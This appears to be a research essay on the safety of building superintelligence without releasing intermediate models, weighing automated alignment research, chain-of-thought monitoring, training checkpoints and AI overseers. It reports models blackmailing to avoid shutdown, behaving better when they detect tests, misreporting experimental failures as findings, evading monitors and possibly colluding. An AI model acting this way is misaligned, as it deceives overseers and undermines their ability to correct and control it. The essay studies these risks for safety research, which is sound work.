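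Alignment needs research that improves a measurable score, such as reducing sycophancy on a benchmark, and ordinary empirical science, such as finding out how a model learned to deceive. It also needs largely conceptual work, such as deciding whether the combined evidence shows that a superintelligence is safe. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that experiments will be enough to produce an expert-level researcher, but he expects that getting from there to a safe superintelligence will take a lot of conceptual work. Both Anthropic studies used problems that could be scored automatically, so they are poor evidence about how well AI would do the other kinds of research.

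Tests on more open-ended work are less encouraging. The research group Epoch AI has been testing whether models can do its staff's jobs, such as planning research and writing short articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) graded models by the standards that employees have to meet. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An automated alignment researcher that made the same mistake could report that a model is incapable of something dangerous when the experiment had just cut it off.

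Newer models did not change the result. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two that led Epoch's index of benchmarks. In the October test, Hong and colleagues had found that models were better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended tasks that require judgement.

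Models can struggle with research even when success is easy to measure. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one such test, in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved only 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The agents in the Anthropic studies could make hundreds of cheap attempts and build on published methods, so their task may have been easier in more than one way.

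These results could soon be out of date. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a training program with an AI model's help. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6. Epoch has also dropped a chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 can usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. But both tasks were easy to judge, unlike most of what a safety decision depends on.

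### Convincing research that is wrong

The Institute's researchers think the plan could fail even if none of the agents is scheming. If the agents find no way to align their successor, the developer at least knows that they failed. The developer is worse off if the agents produce wrong research that convinces everyone.

Mistakes of this kind may be harder to catch in an AI system's work than in a person's. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. AI systems also make mistakes that no person would, so reviewers don't look for them. An agent might, for example, give a test of scheming a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. As the agents produce more, reviewers have less time for each result. Eventually the agents' arguments may rely on concepts that people can't understand.

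Correct studies can also lead to a false conclusion. Suppose ten studies all suggest that the next model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, which has a 5% chance of being false. The chance that all ten are misleading is then at least 5%. Copies of one AI model have the same weights and training, so their studies are more likely to share a mistake than those of a human team.

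In most sciences, someone eventually corrects such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley and then Einstein's theory changed their minds. With alignment, a developer might put a misaligned AI to work before anyone found the error. A critic of Carlsmith's essay added that research on making AI more capable doesn't have this problem, because developers can recover from a failure and ultimately measure success by things like revenue. If so, AI may be able to automate capabilities research earlier than alignment research, however hard people work on alignment.

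Carlsmith's main reply is that people can begin with research they know how to judge. Once AI can do experimental alignment work, they can use a lot of that work to find better ways of judging other research. For example, they could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach the same results. They could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and test what kind of AI help lets people spot them. He also points out that the first automated researcher only has to be as good as an expert, so its work is much easier to judge than a superintelligence's.

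This is a good answer for models that are not scheming. Carlsmith accepts that a schemer could do well wherever it knew people could check its work and badly everywhere else. The Institute's researchers see a problem even without schemers, because nobody can confirm that good performance carries over to tasks people can't judge. They suggest practising on tasks experts can judge but non-experts can't, or on research people finished after the model's training ended.

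Clymer answers that AI only has to do better than the people it replaces, who also make mistakes and seek approval. He doesn't think faults must build up from one generation of AI to the next. He compares alignment to a ball in a bowl. After a small change, the AIs doing the research find and repair whatever broke, just as a nudged ball rolls back to the middle. A big enough change knocks the ball over the rim. Clymer says he doesn't know whether alignment works like this. His argument also requires the AIs' failures to be no more alike than people's, and the Institute's paper gives good reasons to doubt this when the AIs are all copies of one model. Even if he is right, his argument doesn't help a project that jumps straight to superintelligence, because that jump is the largest change possible.

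### What a direct project could borrow

A project that trains intermediate models without releasing them can still build its own automated researcher. It loses only the evidence outside use would give about whether to trust that researcher. A project without a suitable model of its own would have to use someone else's.

A developer can already buy help with experiments. Anthropic sold access to Opus 4.6, the model used in the April study, and has published the code for both studies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, lists the newer Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) it reads and $40 per million it writes. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the model the automated research intern he had wanted, according to Latent Space. A buyer wouldn't have to depend on one supplier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in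 *The Epoch Brief*, report that Google's best model had tied with Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index in October, close behind the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

A direct project that bought this help would rely on companies that release intermediate models. If no developer released a model before superintelligence, none of them would have a public model to use.

Borrowing also has practical limits. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the safety filters on public models sometimes interfere with alignment tasks. A company as secretive as Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) may also not want to send its research through a competitor's computers. It could run a model with downloadable weights on its own machines, but Mantell and Stewart put the best of these six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. The project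 couldn't examine a closed model's weights or training data, but many more people would have used that model than any model the project kept to itself, so someone would be more likely to have noticed its faults.

It is harder to borrow research that fits the final system. Wen and colleagues found that their agents tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they worked with. A method found on small Qwen models brought no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4, so there is little reason to expect it to work on the new kind of learner that SSI hopes to build. The agents could experiment on that learner directly only if the project had an early, weak version to give them, which would itself be an intermediate model.

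A borrowed researcher could therefore replace Agent 0, at least for work that people can check, but not the later agents. Under the Institute's plan, Agent 0 would align a system slightly more capable than itself. In a project with no intermediate models, the borrowed researcher would have to align the superintelligence as its first task.

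## What studying and releasing weaker models teaches about stronger ones

A borrowed researcher's lessons from today's models would help a direct project only if they still held for a superintelligence. Stepwise developers also extrapolate from weaker models to stronger ones whenever they train a new model, but over a much smaller gap, and they now have some experience of when this fails.

### Training that carried over and training that didn't

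In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI system learns that it is about to be shut down and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Some models, including Anthropic's Claude 4, tried to blackmail the engineer.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced Claude's behaviour to a gap in its safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. That was enough while people mainly used Claude for conversation. But Claude 4 also worked as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks by itself, and in that role it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from human text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. No model had learned to hide anything, but a method that worked on earlier models failed on a later one because people had given it a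 different kind of work.

The obvious remedy was to train Claude on dilemmas much like the ones in the test. Kutasov and colleagues compared several versions of this training against a less direct approach, in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens of training text | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
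| Dilemmas like the test's, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the best of the near-copies, with less than a twentieth of the text. It also improved Claude's behaviour more in an audit that covered many other situations. Training on near-copies improved the test score without improving the results of separate audits, which is harmful if it hides a fault that developers were using the test to find. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies. That model almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which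 had the newer training.

Some of the newer training used documents instead of conversations. Claude read documents about its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and stories about AI systems behaving admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories was about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

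This is good evidence that alignment training can carry over to very different situations, but weaker evidence that it carries over to different levels of ability. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. Anthropic has applied the methods to every model it has released since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. The remedies in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* also still worked on larger models, but those models were only slightly larger.

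Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less optimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The blackmail research had already shown signs of this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as if it had learned how to behave only for a character called Claude. Even Opus 4.5 answered differently when the researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked what "you" think.

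Transfer is hard to predict partly because it depends on what a model learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models that then received identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had read. A developer that reuses most of its training from one generation to the next has some protection against such surprises, but a direct project that built a new kind of learner would have very little.

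### The easy version of the problem

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that developers have so far faced only the easy version of the problem. He is happy with how current models behave but very worried about future ones. People can still read a record of what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable. The misaligned models found so far were detectable because they wrote down their plans, misbehaved openly and fell for invented scenarios. Once developers can see a fault, they can keep trying fixes until one works.

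Hubinger expects faults to become harder to see, partly because more capable models will be better at hiding them. His other reason is that a language model can play many characters, including its best guess at a cunning superintelligence. A weak model plays that character badly and scores poorly, so training favours simpler characters, such as a melodramatic villain who resorts to blackmail. A strong model could play the superintelligence well enough to score highly, so the same training could produce a much more dangerous character, even if every earlier model was fine or easy to correct.

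Hubinger worries most about reinforcement learning on tasks that last for months, such as running a business, because these tasks reward acquiring money and influence. A model that learned to pursue its own goals over that long would have a reason to pretend to share its developer's values, so that training would not change its goals. In early 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophe from this at 20–25%. By late 2025 he thought developers had done too little of this kind of training for anyone to have seen the problem.

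Jordan Taylor of the UK AI Security Institute, speaking personally, thinks people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things, but that "we might be playing on easy-mode today". Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes the same phrase and gives the reason that present models "aren't really superhuman".

A researcher who replied to Hubinger thinks the hard version of the problem may never arise. Each model only has to help align a slightly more capable successor. For most of its training, that successor is less capable than the model overseeing it, so there is time to instil good values early. The misaligned characters a model might play also come from human text, which contains no real superintelligence to imitate, so a model trying to play a superintelligence might just produce clever-sounding nonsense.

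Hubinger answered that AI progress is exponential, so the gap between each model and the next keeps growing. Whether it does depends on how capability is measured. If successive generations can do tasks that take a person one, two, four, eight and 16 hours, the gap grows from one hour to eight, but each generation still handles tasks only twice as long as the last one could. Another commenter, who had worked on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, pointed out that its scores have risen linearly. Similarly, in chess, computers became exponentially faster from the 1960s onwards, but the programs' ratings rose by a fairly steady 400 points a decade.

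In Engels and colleagues' model of oversight, the chance of success depends on the difference in ratings between overseer and model, so a steady rise in ratings would leave each overseer with the same chance as the last. But neither ratings nor the length of tasks directly measures how hard it is to check a model's work. The reply to Hubinger is reasonable only for a developer who takes small steps, because a jump straight to superintelligence would be enormous however it was measured.

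### Reasoning that models don't write down

Since 2024, many models have worked through problems in writing before they answer. People and other models can read this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of bad intentions. This has helped make misaligned models easy to catch, but research from 2026 suggests that the advantage is disappearing. Reading the chain of thought works only if the model needs to write down its reasoning and doesn't tailor it to whoever might be reading.

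Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied both conditions at OpenAI. They found that a model's ability to reason without writing anything down improves with its pretraining, the initial stage in which it learns to predict text. The usual measure of pretraining is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(wᵢ) )

Here p(wᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th word of a text before seeing it, and N is the number of words. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. A model with lower perplexity can work out more without writing out its reasoning. Better pretraining lowers perplexity, so Wang and colleagues expect chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

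Research on whether models can control their reasoning shows the risk of relying on findings from one generation. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their chains of thought, and called this good news. Larger models were slightly better at it, but more training after pretraining quickly made models worse. By November, Wang and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase this control. The earlier result may have been right about the models it covered, but a developer who expected it to keep holding would have been wrong within eight months.

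Newer models fit the trend. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the UK institute's pre-release tests also show newer systems becoming harder to oversee.

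These findings are bad news, but they are also one of the best arguments for intermediate models. A developer who knows how silent reasoning varies with perplexity can predict that a safety method will weaken before having to depend on it. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers more evidence for this relationship and asks every leading laboratory to publish its own figures. A project with only one model would have a single data point, which can't show a trend. Even a good trend may not hold if the design changes. The same post cites reports that GPT-6 Astra passes information through some of its layers repeatedly, and notes that changes of this kind can increase silent reasoning further.

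### Aircraft and Linux

A laboratory can learn all of this without releasing anything. Anthropic ran its own tests while it was still training the Claude 4 models and discovered their tendency to blackmail. Patel argued to Sutskever that public use teaches something more, as it did with aircraft and Linux.

The history of aircraft partly supports Patel. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air. Their maker had tested a section of the fuselage by pressurising it repeatedly, and it had lasted far longer than the aircraft did in service. The result was misleading because an earlier test had strained the section's metal in a way that made it more resistant to fatigue. After the crashes, investigators repeatedly pressurised a whole fuselage in a tank of water until it split, and found that the metal had failed from fatigue. Designers of later airliners used these findings.

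Flying the Comet revealed a fault that careful testing had missed, which is Patel's point. But an aircraft doesn't behave better in a test because investigators are watching, as an AI model might. Metal fatigue also works the same way in the next aircraft, while lessons about alignment transfer less reliably between models, as the blackmail research showed. Finally, the aircraft industry survived the crashes and could investigate them, but a system capable of taking over would leave no one to investigate, which is the problem of the first critical try.

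Linux is a less comforting example than Patel's argument suggests. In 2016 its developers fixed a flaw, nicknamed Dirty COW, that let an ordinary user of a computer take full control of it. The flaw had been there for nine years, on a vast number of machines, in code anyone could read. Ordinary use never triggered it, and it was found when someone caught an attacker exploiting it. A tendency to seize power when there is a real opportunity would be much more like Dirty COW than like a weak fuselage, because millions of people could use the model every day without creating the conditions in which the tendency appears.

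### What public use has exposed

Public use is very good at finding faults that are rare but not hidden. If a fault appears in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the fault appears once in 100,000 conversations. An audit of 2,300 sessions, about the size of the one Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos Preview, would have a 2.3% chance of encountering it. If 3,000 employees each had 100 conversations with the model, the chance that at least one of them would encounter it would be 95%. In ten million public conversations, the fault would appear about a hundred times, often enough for people to notice a pattern.

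This calculation makes internal use look almost as good as release, but it assumes that employees talk to the model about the same things as the public, and they might not. OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o before release, but according to Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, the update's sycophancy became clear only when users reported it. Few engineers testing a chatbot sincerely tell it that they are prophets, but some users do, and they are the people flattery could hurt most.

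OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that its test results had looked good and that it had no specific test for sycophancy, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. The company could therefore have found the problem by taking those testers more seriously. After the public found the problem, developers knew to test for sycophancy, and a laboratory that releases nothing can use those tests too.

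Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, failed more crudely. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a change that had led Grok to echo extremist posts by users. The researcher who replied to Hubinger gives this as an example of a mistake that a company can learn from and avoid repeating. That is true, but xAI could probably have learned the same thing from a few hours of testing with hostile posts, with much less harm.

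Many of the more alarming faults of 2026 came to light in ways other than public use. Lindsey mentions AI systems that attacked real people's computers or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, including an incident during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. The Anthropic alignment team's page, *Alignment*, lists an October report on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use. OpenAI was also using its long-running model, which had failed in ways its tests missed, only inside the company. This makes sense because a laboratory's most capable models spend their first months with its own staff, who give them long tasks and access to powerful tools. Internal use may be better than public use at revealing what a capable agent does when it has a lot of freedom, though public use is better at showing how ordinary people and a model affect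 each other.

Release can also provide evidence that a fault is rare. If nobody had seen a fault in 300 million conversations, its rate would probably be below one in 100 million. No laboratory could test on that scale with its own staff, which is why Anthropic's continuity argument depended on public use. But this evidence covers only faults that someone would recognise, in situations like those that have already arisen.

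### Models that recognise a test

Another advantage of real use over testing is that nobody has to persuade the model that the situation is real. In one version of the blackmail scenario in its 2025 study, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed someone in 55% of the cases where it concluded that the situation was real, and in fewer than 7% of those where it concluded that it was a test. All of the cases were tests, so these rates don't show how often Claude would blackmail anyone in practice, but they do suggest that a model that always recognised tests could look much safer than it was.

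Researchers have tried to get around this by intervening on the model's internals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites work in which Lindsey's team altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less aware of being tested. Some kinds of misbehaviour then became more common, so part of the model's good behaviour in tests had depended on that awareness. An online commenter suggested that the training on ethical advice might similarly have worked by making Claude more inclined to treat the dilemmas as tests. The better results in a broader audit are some evidence against this explanation, but a model could also recognise an audit as a test.

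Publishing a test also makes it easier for later models to recognise, since their training data may include descriptions of it. Kutasov and colleagues dealt with this by experimenting on models whose pretraining had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail study. A developer without older models of its own could not take that precaution.

Release solves only part of the problem. A model that can tell a test from real use may also be able to tell ordinary use from a real chance to seize power, and might behave well in both tests and ordinary use. Real use also includes work inside the laboratory. Hubinger suggests evaluating models on records of the actual work that laboratory staff give them, such as AI research, because a misaligned model could do the most damage there. He expects that models will eventually detect even these evaluations, because records of past work differ from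 later work. Until then, a laboratory that releases nothing could use this method as well as any other laboratory.

### The price of learning in public

The GPT-4o episode also shows that releasing a model can cause the faults that release reveals. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like flattery, so training on those ratings encouraged the model to flatter them. A company with no customers would have had no such ratings and no commercial reason to want them, which supports SSI's argument for insulation. It could still make a similar mistake by training on its own staff's approval, though probably on a smaller scale.

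Misuse is a more direct risk of releasing models. According to a UK government announcement about the AI Security Institute's tests, there was still some way around the safeguards of every system tested. The safeguards are improving. Between two generations of models, the time the institute's experts took to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's rules, rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. But several hours is not long for a determined attacker. As models become more capable, a successful attack does more damage, so releasing a model to find its faults becomes less worthwhile even though finding them becomes more important.

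The institute's work also shows that outsiders can look for faults in a model without it being released to the public. A few dozen experts cannot use a model in as many ways as millions of people would, but they are better at looking for dangers that ordinary use would never trigger. For alignment in particular, that advantage may outweigh the lost variety. Release is hard to replace for studying sycophancy and similar faults, which depend on how all sorts of people use a model. But deliberate deception and sabotage depend more on what the model can do and how closely anyone looks, and laboratories have found most of their evidence about them by experiment.

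### What the public learns

Releasing models informs the public about AI progress in a way that experiments inside a laboratory cannot. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay on OpenAI's website, Pachocki (2026) recalls a night in mid-2023 when he and a colleague saw the first results that convinced them they could scale up the training of models that reason. They realised they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetime, and wondered how to alert people to it. OpenAI released its first such model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Before then, a few people at one company had much better evidence about where AI was going than governments or the public did, for more than a year. If a project went directly to superintelligence without releasing intermediate models, that gap would last until the superintelligence was built.

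Sutskever came to put more weight on gradual release for this reason. The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 gives some idea of how it can work. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) told a general audience that the new model was more capable and better at avoiding monitoring, a subject few people outside AI research would otherwise have read about. A laboratory could publish the same findings without releasing the model, as Anthropic did when it described its concerns about Model 2, but readers would then have to trust its account and could not see for themselves what the model could do.

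Public experience can also mislead. If Hubinger is right that developers have faced only the easy version of the alignment problem, people who use well-behaved models every day may come to think the problem is nearly solved shortly before it becomes much harder. Like the developers, they would be generalizing from weak models to strong ones, but with less information about where that inference might fail.

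## What a direct project could use instead of released predecessors

If a project releases nothing, the public has no weaker models to learn from. The project's staff still need something to study, as well as help with the research and with judging the final system's work. SSI has not explained where it would find these. Outsiders have to infer what might work from research that others did for other purposes, mostly on language models.

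### Copies saved during training

Developers save copies of a model's weights throughout training, mainly so they can resume after a hardware failure. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a working model that staff can question and test. A 100-day run with one checkpoint a day produces 99 intermediate models as well as the final one.

These models would not be evenly spaced in ability. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting text falls roughly like this as the computing power C spent on training grows:

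error ∝ C^(−0.05)

By this rule, a model trained with 1% of the final system's computing power has an error about 26% higher. The error is 12% higher with 10% of the computing power and 3.5% higher with half. The early copies would therefore differ a lot and the last 50 hardly at all. The rule compares separate finished models, so it is only a rough guide to unfinished ones. It may not hold at all for a new kind of learner, which could make most of its progress in a few hours between two daily copies.

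Saved copies are most useful if bad dispositions build up slowly. Much of the evidence on this comes from emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour broadly. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) describes the original experiment. Researchers trained a model to answer harmless programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. The model also began to suggest self-harm and express racist and sexist views in conversations unrelated to code.

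*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes this change as a sudden "snap". If dangerous dispositions arrive that way, staff could find nothing wrong with one saved copy of the model and a great deal wrong with the next. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which tracked models during training, is a little more encouraging. When a model learned from flawed code, its score on a test for insecure code rose above normal slightly before its scores on broader tests did. Staff who tested for insecure code might therefore get a short warning. Models also became misaligned in far fewer steps when they learned by copying examples than when they learned by reinforcement, so a project would have to save copies more often when training on examples.

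Some of the suddenness may come from how researchers measure misalignment. The main score in "Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" counts an answer as misaligned only if it gets one of the two worst grades. If a model's answers slowly got worse but stayed just short of those grades, its score would not change, and one more small step would then look like a sudden change. A project could avoid this by keeping the full range of grades for every copy.

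A direct project would also have to test for more than ability. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training a model to play a character changed its behaviour persistently and across many situations but left its general abilities intact. Later training may not completely undo such a change. After researchers retrained one misaligned model on good health advice, an internal feature linked to a "toxic persona" weakened but did not return to its original level. Staff can detect what remains only if they still have a copy of the model from before the fault appeared.

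Checkpoints can also show which stage of training taught a model to hide something. *Where does hint following and concealment arise* compares four public checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3, one from each main stage, so it can show in which stage a habit began but not how suddenly. The same researcher had found that eleven finished models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but had to write out their reasoning to use hints that required real calculation.

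All of these models were far weaker than a superintelligence, and in the misalignment experiments researchers deliberately chose the bad training data. Nobody has observed a model develop a lasting goal of gaining power during ordinary training, so nobody knows how many copies that would take.

A checkpoint could also oversee its successors. If a fault appeared on day 45, the copy from day 44 would be nearly as capable as the faulty one and would not share the fault. But staff would have to know that the day 44 copy was safe, which is the same problem as trusting any predecessor. If they examine checkpoints only after the run ends, the project is still direct, but they may find the fault too late. If they stop at each important checkpoint, decide whether to continue and use that copy, the project has become a private stepwise one.

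### Small models built the same way

A project could train small models with the same design and the same kinds of data as the final system. SSI presumably does this already. Patel asked Sutskever how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, could tell the next transformer from an idea that would break down later. Patel said researchers had come to trust the transformer only as it kept working with more computing power. Sutskever agreed with that account and recalled that researchers in the 1990s could sometimes give only tiny demonstrations of good ideas, which convinced nobody.

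Developers can use small models to predict some things about large ones very well. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's error in predicting text from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Particular abilities are harder to forecast, even when the skills behind them improve smoothly. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task 0.5% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes it 61% of the time. A project that measured single steps could predict this jump. But nobody knows what the single steps towards deception or power seeking are, or therefore what to measure in a small model.

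Trends can also reverse. Larger models had been doing worse on a test of judging whether a past bet was sensible, regardless of its outcome, until GPT-4 did much better. Models' control over their chains of thought rises slightly with size but falls with further training and, as OpenAI also found, with more time to think. A superintelligence would probably be larger than any small model, have more training and think for longer, so these trends would have opposite effects on its control. Small models alone can't show which effect would be larger.

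Small models are therefore good subjects for studying a training method, but they are too weak to oversee the final system or to do much research. A project could learn more by building larger ones. If it started with a model one ten-thousandth the size of the final system and grew by at most 4.7 times per step, the increase across which Anthropic's automated remedies still worked, it would need six steps to reach full size. The models built along the way would be intermediate models, so the project would be on the direct route in name only.

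### The finished system, held back

The best subject for study would be the final system itself, because staff would not have to guess whether their findings carried over to another system. They would need to limit it while they studied it. Stopping its training early would just give them another checkpoint, but they could limit how long it thinks or what it knows.

Limiting its thinking time would be easy, but would probably make the system harder to monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, tested monitors on models that spent different amounts of effort on reasoning. It scored each monitor like this:

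score = (share of bad cases caught) × (share of good cases cleared)

A monitor that is right about 90% of the bad cases and 90% of the harmless ones scores 0.81, while one that always raises the alarm scores 0. According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor. Models also have more control over what they write when they think for less time, so a superintelligence that had to answer quickly might leave less evidence of its intentions and choose that evidence more carefully. Giving a weaker system plenty of time would probably be safer, but that system would be an intermediate model.

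A time limit also wouldn't change the system's goals. If the system was misaligned, its quick answers would serve the same ends as its slow ones, only less skilfully. This could help researchers, because a quick answer might expose a plan that a slower one would hide. But many good answers under a time limit would be weak evidence of how the system would behave without one. Staff could safely rely on the time-limited system only for work they could check without trusting it, such as a mathematical proof.

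Further training might make a held-back system easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding a model when its written reasoning is informative about the output that follows. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning c reduces uncertainty about the output y:

I(c; y) = H(y) − H(y | c)

Here H is uncertainty in bits. If a model gives two answers equally often, the mutual information is one bit when its reasoning always makes clear which answer is coming and zero when the reasoning gives no clue. The method needs no monitor during training, so it doesn't directly reward a model for fooling one.

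Bakker and Anwar tested a training method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because earlier training had compressed it or taught the models to evade a monitor. Monitoring improved in all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models with undamaged reasoning. This suggests that the decline in monitorability may be partly reversible, and a secretive project could use the method as easily as any other project. But reasoning can make clear what a system is about to do without revealing why. A superintelligence might give a sound technical argument for a design that it preferred for other reasons.

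Sutskever told Patel that a superintelligence could be both useful and narrow, and that there could be lots of narrow ones. A system that knew everything about chip design but nothing about people or computer security would find it harder to deceive its makers. It would also be less useful for alignment research, which requires understanding neural networks, deception and what people value. Those are the subjects a project would most want to keep from a system it didn't trust. Sutskever's eager student would also be narrow only because of what it had studied so far, and it could still learn other subjects. The project would have to control everything it read to keep it narrow.

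Putting limits on the final system would not make the project stepwise, because training would already have produced the full system. For the same reason, the limits would have to work the first time. A thief who copied the weights or an employee who changed a setting could remove them.

### Other companies' models as overseers

According to AISI, developers typically monitor one frontier AI agent with another, which reads the first agent's actions and the text in which it plans them. A direct project could buy access to a public model and use it as the monitor. This model would probably be less likely than a copy of the final system to share that system's goals or hidden faults.

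How far behind the overseer would be depends on how far ahead of its rivals the project was when it finished. In the model of oversight by Engels and colleagues, suppose that the overseer would be 400 points ahead of an equally able opponent. In a single step, it would have these chances of success:

| How far the final system is ahead of the best public model | Chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|
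| 400 points | 50% |
| 800 points | 9% |
| 1,200 points | 1% |
| 1,600 points | 0.1% |

Public models would improve while the project worked, so a company that only just beat its rivals could buy an overseer nearly as capable as its own system. If a new way of learning put the company far ahead, which is what SSI is betting on, the models it could buy would be much less capable than its own system and so less useful as overseers.

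Engels and colleagues advise developers to choose forms of oversight that favour the overseer and in which extra ability helps the overseer more than its opponent. They also think their debate results suggest that a system specialised in judging might stay effective against very persuasive opponents. A direct project could train an outside model as a specialist judge, but it would have full control over the training only if it used a model with downloadable weights, which would be somewhat weaker.

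An outside model might also be poorly suited to monitoring a new design. "Monitoring Monitorability" found that monitors do better when they can read a model's reasoning than when they see only its actions, but a new kind of learner might not write down its reasoning at all. Monitoring actions alone is also getting less reliable. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models evaded a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier ones did. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some properties that make monitoring work are weakening faster than they had expected.

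GPT-6 Astra shows how hard it can be to find out why a model became harder to monitor. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI denies that the new architecture was the cause and attributes the change to the model's greater ability. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues found that some architectural changes increase silent reasoning, but their finding was not specific to Astra. Either cause would be a problem for a direct project, which plans a very large increase in ability and may also change the architecture.

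A project that relied on outside overseers would still be on the direct route, because it would not have built them.

### People and two copies of the system

If the project trusted no AI system, people could still judge debates between two copies of the final system. In theory, a weak judge can settle a dispute between much stronger debaters, but there is less evidence that this works in practice. In experiments by Engels and colleagues, more capable AI judges did better on three of the four sets of questions, while ability made little difference on the fourth. If judging well depends on ability, this is discouraging for human judges, whose ability will not rise along with the debaters'.

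Engels and colleagues excluded collusion between debaters from their analysis, along with the possibility that some positions are easier to argue for whether or not they are true. Their results are therefore not evidence that two copies of a misaligned system would expose each other.

A project could test for collusion by telling one copy to defend an answer that staff knew was false and checking whether the other copy exposed it. The idea is untested, and it could miss collusion because the copies might compete honestly whenever they suspected that staff knew the answer. The project could also train the two debaters on different data so that they would be less likely to share a hidden aim. If their aims were bad in similar ways, though, the debaters could still find it worthwhile to cooperate.

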